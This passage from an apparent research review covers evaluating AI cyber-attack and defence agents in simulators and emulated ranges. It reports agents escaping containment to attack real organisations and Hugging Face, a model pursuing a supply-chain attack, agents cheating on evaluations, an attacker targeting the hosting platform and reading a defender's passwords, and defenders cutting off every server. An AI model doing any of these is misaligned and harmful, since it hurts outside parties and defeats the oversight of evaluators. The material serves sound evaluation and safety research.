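All four attacker tests also used networks built to contain flaws that the agent's actions could exploit, so the success rates are not estimates of how often these agents would break into an ordinary company network.

The NASimEmu agent also faced no defender, so repeating failed exploits only took time. On a monitored network, each attempt is another chance for someone to notice, and the retries that helped the agent could have led a defender to block it.

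Network size may matter most. PenGym's results became much worse as the number of machines grew, and its agents failed on a network larger than either CybORG's or CyGIL's. Nyberg and colleagues report that all the earlier studies they found of trained defenders on emulated networks used fewer than ten machines. Those defenders had trained on the emulated networks themselves, so the studies provide no evidence about transfer from a simulator.

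The teams that ran the tests had built the emulators themselves, so they knew how to fix faults that might have given an outside group more trouble. But they also reported their failures in useful detail, including CybORG's four failed agents and PenGym's near-total failure. Without those results, the evidence would look much more favourable to simulators.

The attacker results support only the limited claim that a trained policy can work on virtual machines without further training if the simulator gets the relevant rules right and the two networks match closely. A perfect score in the simulator does not show that either condition holds. The defender results are less encouraging, because even the better trained defender often did more harm than good.

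### What the results mean for language models

Apart from the single Claude run, these experiments tested small policies or simple rules. NASim let through traffic that should have been blocked, and PenGym's agents learned an attack that depended on this error. A language model that hasn't practised in the gym can't learn to rely on a simulator's mistakes in this way, so PenGym's 0–2% success rate doesn't predict how one would do on the same virtual machines.

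A language model can also use the record of earlier attempts in its prompt. If the same exploit has failed five times, the model may infer that a firewall is blocking it and try another route. A table-based agent has no such record to use when its observation hasn't changed. But the record doesn't always help, since language models also got stuck repeating actions in NetSecGame.

The successful transfers also provide almost no evidence about whether language models would succeed, even when trained agents had a 100% success rate. CyGIL's agents had learned a working attack on one network before they returned to it. A language model that has never practised on that network would have to find the attack during the test.

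Testing a language model in a simulator it wasn't trained in is useful if its score there predicts its score on matching virtual machines. Simulator errors can distort that score even though they don't change the model. In the original NASim, a model that tried an exploit the firewall should block would get credit for an attack that can't work outside the simulator. A model that avoided the exploit because of the firewall would miss the shortcut and take longer to win.

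The defender experiment also suggests that a simulator with the wrong rate of false alarms can rank language models incorrectly, even if none of them trained in it. If every simulated alert is accurate, a model that investigates before acting could score worse than one that shuts down a machine at every alert. With realistic false alarms, the model that investigates could score better.

The results for small policies are more relevant when developers train a language model in a gym with reinforcement learning, because the model could then learn to exploit the simulator's errors, as PenGym's agents did. What it had already learned about networks in general might partly protect it, but none of these experiments tested that.

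Researchers could test this directly, without any training, by giving several language models the same list of actions in a simulator and on matching virtual machines, running each many times, and comparing the scores. If the models ranked in the same order in both, the simulator would be useful for comparing their choices, even if its scores were too high overall. If the order changed, researchers could use the logs from the virtual machines to help find which of the simulator's rules was responsible. None of the experiments described here made this comparison.

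## Testing language-model agents with shell access on emulated networks

Testers of frontier language models usually give the model a goal and shell access to an attacking machine on an emulated network, rather than a list of actions to choose from. They let the model work until it reaches the goal or runs out of time or tokens.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a cyber range called The Last Ones. The attack has 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance and ending with control of the whole network, which has four subnets and about 20 hosts, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

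AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Scores were still rising when the tokens ran out, so attempts that failed might have succeeded with a larger budget.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for a newer checkpoint of the same model. That checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. It was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The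 earlier checkpoint had failed there, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so its failure was little evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones and succeeded nine times between them, a gap of three or more successes would still appear about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely.

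By July, the best models were close to the maximum score on The Last Ones. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and that both nearly completed the attack.

### How testers score partial progress

AISI counts the steps a model completes and plots the average against the tokens used. This gives some information about the attempts that fail. Mythos Preview's average of 22 in April includes three complete attacks, so the other seven attempts averaged

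$$\frac{10 \times 22 - 3 \times 32}{7} \approx 18$$

steps. A pass-or-fail score would treat an attempt that got more than halfway the same as one that never got into the network.

The steps aren't equally hard, however, and the count depends on how the designers divided the attack. One difficult step can stop a model that could have completed all the later ones, as may have happened in Cooling Tower. The Decoder notes that these scores can't show whether a model lacked a particular cyber skill or couldn't sustain a plan over a long attack.

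Counting steps also requires a known route, and a network without planted weaknesses doesn't have one. For such targets, the AI security lab Irregular built FrontierCyber, a benchmark that uses real phones, databases and networks with their defences in place. Help Net Security's *Scoring AI hackers when there is no answer key* (2026) describes how Irregular hides identifiable items where an attacker shouldn't be able to see them. For example, a web browser shouldn't reveal which apps are on a phone, so Irregular installs an app with a unique name. If that name appears in the model's reasoning, the model has probably got past the browser's limits, even if it never reaches its goal. Graders also give credit for finding a real flaw or building part of an exploit.

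Any of these scores can include progress that the model made by cheating. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that captured 19 of 27 flags (hidden strings that prove access) on a commercial training network. The agent had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14 of the flags.

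### Zero Energy, a range with no planted route

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its defenses include signed or encrypted internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators, and endpoint protection software that detects and blocks attacks on each machine. AISI did not deliberately include a route for the model to find. The model starts with network access but no login, and must gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part of the network.

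*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run on the hardened range. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it had the best score on The Last Ones a few months earlier. Each range seems to separate models only within a narrow band of ability, with The Last Ones too easy for GPT-5.6 Sol and the hardened range too hard.

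AISI observed the successful models forming hypotheses about the protected services, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. It had not seen this behaviour in any of its earlier ranges, and an agent limited to a fixed list of actions could not behave this way.

The range was easier than AISI intended because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. AISI also turned off some Windows security features that didn't work well on its virtual machines. It is therefore unclear how often the models would have succeeded on the network as designed.

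The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the range's security design. Peter Haigh, the centre's deputy chief technology officer, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. But he thinks the test network may be more secure than many live ones.

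### Missing defenders, users and penalties

In some respects, these ranges are less realistic than a gym. In CAGE Challenge 4, an attacker faces five blue agents and shares the network with green agents. AISI's first two ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, and AISI says models are not penalized for actions that would trigger security alerts. Zero Energy has endpoint protection, but no person or AI system responds to attacks, and the range has no real users.

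An attack is easier in some ways on a network without users, but the attacker has no normal traffic to hide in and no employees to phish. In one of Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments, the attacking agent sent 21 phishing emails, but there was nobody to open them.

The lack of any penalty for being noticed is probably more important, because a range without detection measures attack skill but not evasion. Irregular tests evasion separately, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on evasion. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 51%.

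An agent that is easy to notice may still succeed against weak monitoring. AISI had frontier models look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its own research platform, which had the same detection systems as the live platform. One basic commercial alerting system didn't flag any of the agents' activity as a security event.

### Adding a language-model defender

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues put a language-model attacker and defender on the same network. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, which had shell access. The defender was either another copy of Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a smaller model designed to run on an organisation's own hardware. The team first used two MHBench networks and gave the attacker 60 minutes.

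| Defence | Flags captured, 6 machines | Flags captured, 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30, depending on the machine |
| A separate agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent with full control of every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

The two defending models got almost identical results. The single agent with full control cost only $1.31 to $6.41 in model fees per session.

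But on the 30-machine network, the defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable. They faced no penalty because nobody was trying to use the servers. Hicks and colleagues expect this kind of defence from agents trained in gyms without simulated users, but these language models arrived at it on real machines without any training in a gym.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues say their defenders reduced the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but this range leaves out the weaker defences. With one machine defended, the attacker still captured 67% of the flags on the small network and 60% to 70% on the large one. They also say a defender on a database server protected 33% of the flags, but the attacker captured the same 20 flags as it did with no defender.

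The researchers then used two larger networks from CYBER RANGES, a company that runs exercises for governments and armed forces. The defender had a 30-minute head start, a full description of the network and the administrators' passwords.

| Network | Defender | Time | Machines captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Technology company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
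| Technology company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Two linked organisations | None | About 48 h over five sessions | All 15, plus one outside the original plan |
| Two linked organisations | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Two linked organisations | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

The defender's effect is smaller than it looks. For the company network, the table shows whichever of two undefended sessions went better for the attacker. In the other, the attacker also captured only six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. On the second network, the attacker had about 48 hours without a defender but less than seven against Opus 4.6. In one undefended session of 4 hours and 10 minutes, it captured only three machines.

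The alias2-mini defender on the second network never detected the attack and put its firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls. The attacker still captured nothing, mainly because the network already had strong passwords and limits on login attempts.

The logs contain better evidence for using real machines. On the company network, Opus 4.6 changed the administrators' passwords but left the default passwords on the monitoring system. The attacker logged in to that system and found the new passwords in its records of the defender's commands. In a simulator, changing a password would normally just stop the old one from working, unless the designer had anticipated this leak. On the same network, alias2-mini locked itself out after four hours by changing its own machine's login settings, another mistake that is possible in few gyms.

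### Testing defences against a fixed attack

*COHORT* (Frydman, Zilberman and colleagues, 2026) keeps the attacker fixed so that any change in the result comes from the defence. Caldera runs one of four scripted attacks: data theft, ransomware, lateral movement, or smuggling data out through DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. The emulated network runs the actual firmware of commercial firewalls and routers. GPT-5.4 mini reads a report of the attack, proposes a change to the network and writes the device commands. Caldera then repeats the attack.

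If $s$ is the share of attack steps that succeed, the effectiveness of a change is

$$s_{\text{before}} - s_{\text{after}}.$$

A change counts as a success if this value is above zero, and if the compromised machine can still contact another local machine and load a page from the internet. These connection checks are a simple substitute for ordinary users, but they rule out the defence that worked well on the 30-machine network.

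Frydman and colleagues tried 1,782 changes on three networks. They compared one agent that did everything with separate agents for proposing and implementing a change, then added a critic that could send the commands back for revision. The last column shows the average model fee divided by the success rate.

| Arrangement of GPT-5.4 mini | Success rate | Average fee per attempt | Fee per success |
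|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.7% | $0.09 | $0.84 |
| Separate roles | 38.6% | $0.22 | $0.57 |
| Separate roles and a critic | 46.7% | $0.47 | $1.01 |

The same model succeeded more than four times as often in one setup as in another, so a low score from a single setup may be a poor measure of what the model can do. The critic raised the success rate, but it also made each success more expensive and the resulting changes somewhat more likely to break a connection.

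Results also varied by type of defence. Restrictions on individual machines, such as tighter file permissions, worked in 63.3% of 341 attempts, but filtering traffic at firewalls and routers worked in only 5.8% of 139. Many of the filtering rules were correctly written, but the model put them on a device that the attack traffic didn't pass through, or after an earlier rule that already allowed the traffic. This weakness would not show up in CAGE Challenge 4, because the simulator carries out the "block traffic" action correctly whenever a blue agent chooses it.

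The most successful type of defence stopped user accounts from running particular programs that the attack used, and it worked in 82.1% of 39 attempts. A language model with a shell could often switch to another program, which a scripted attacker can't do. Frydman and colleagues exclude attackers that adapt, and acknowledge that the defending model could tailor its changes to the attack that later tests them. The connection checks would also miss some serious disruption, such as employees losing access to a file server.

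Neither *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* nor *COHORT* combines an attacker that adapts with users who need the network. Emulation does not rule out this combination, since Nyberg and colleagues' range had simulated employees and deducted points for taking machines offline. The two papers also do much of their testing on fairly simple office networks. *BlueSTAR* (2026) tests language-model defenders on two ranges that connect a Windows office network to industrial equipment, one controlling power distribution and the other a water tank.

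### Run time, resets and lost runs

On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. A hundred runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median would cost about $16,800 and take about 1,540 hours, although testers could shorten this time by running several copies of the network at once.

This makes it hard to run enough attempts. Suppose one model's true success rate is 30% and another's is 60%. A tester would need about 42 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is roughly four times as many as AISI ran on The Last Ones. AISI has released optstop, a tool that saves some of this effort by ending tests once their results are precise enough.

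Testers also have to restore the machines between attempts. Frydman and colleagues did this using saved copies of their emulated devices. If the software updates itself between runs, later runs may be harder or easier. FrontierCyber therefore records the exact software versions, settings and scoring rules for each evaluation.

Runs can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 ten times on the commercial training network, and eight runs ended early because of dropped connections or tools that stopped responding. Counting these as failures would understate the model's ability, but excluding them would leave only two runs. In sessions longer than eight hours, the software running the agent also had to shorten the session text. This removed passwords the agent had found, and the agent repeated work it had already done.

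### Containment failures in 2026

A model with a shell can act on any system its machine can reach. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI has acknowledged the incident and says Astra, then unreleased, wasn't involved.

AISI had its own incident that month. It had given its agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters for dangerous cyber activity so that it could measure what the models could do in conditions like those of a capable human attacker. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving one of the testing systems. AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October, it published an analysis of why Claude Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, meaning one made through software or services that other organisations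 rely on.

Smaller versions of the problem occur inside ranges. When defences blocked Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' attacker, it targeted the platform hosting the range and the defender's own machine. The researchers added instructions that put both off limits. In another run, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker read the defender's instructions, which contained administrators' passwords. The researchers then gave each agent a separate machine.

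Keeping files on separate machines that the model can't reach is a stronger fix than telling it not to read them, because it may not follow the instruction. Blocking internet access is likewise stronger than telling the model not to use it, but it also changes the test, since human attackers can look things up and download tools. Testers could copy some of that material into the isolated network, but they might leave out something a model would have used. On 1 October, AISI described changes to the security of its evaluations and said that work remained.

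An agent in a simulator can't harm an outside organisation, but its list of actions also prevents it from trying. AISI has since looked for this behaviour in simulations, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain activity more often than earlier OpenAI models. These simulations must have given agents more freedom than a typical gym does.

### Using simulators and ranges together

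Researchers could use simulators to test strategies in large numbers of trials that need few resources, and use ranges to gather evidence for claims about what a model can do. Simulators are well suited to testing where to put a single defender. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tried only 3 of the 30 machines on their larger network. One was a web server, and defending it barely helped because the attacker could use nine others with the same flaw. That result follows mostly from the network's layout. In a simulator, the researchers could have tried all 30 machines hundreds of times, then tested a few promising ones on the range.

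Trials would be much slower with language models, though, because waiting for the model's output made Castro and colleagues' simulator runs about 100 times as long. Simulation would mainly save the work of building, resetting and isolating real machines. A faster approach would be to search for strategies with trained policies or scripts, and use the language model only to test the best ones.

Using simulators to decide which models need a range test would be risky, because a low simulator score is weak evidence that a model is safe. The ability in question may also be one that no preset list of actions covers. A model can reach the Critical level in OpenAI's safety framework by devising and carrying out new strategies against hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. A gym that supplies every exploit can't test this, though Zero Energy comes fairly close to doing so.

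Even for strategy trials, researchers would have to check the simulator's results by running some of the same cases on the range. That means building a simulated copy of the range and updating it whenever the range changes. A small group might do better to match one or two networks closely than to try to keep simulated copies of many networks up to date.

Short tasks are another way to get many results with few resources. AISI uses a large set of them to track progress over time, and a few ranges to test longer attacks. For claims about attackers, short tasks seem a better complement to a range than a gym would be, because in both the tasks and the range the model itself has to find and exploit weaknesses in actual systems. Gyms are more useful for testing defence, where a result can depend on hundreds of episodes with users, false alarms and different attackers, and where existing ranges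 have the largest gaps.
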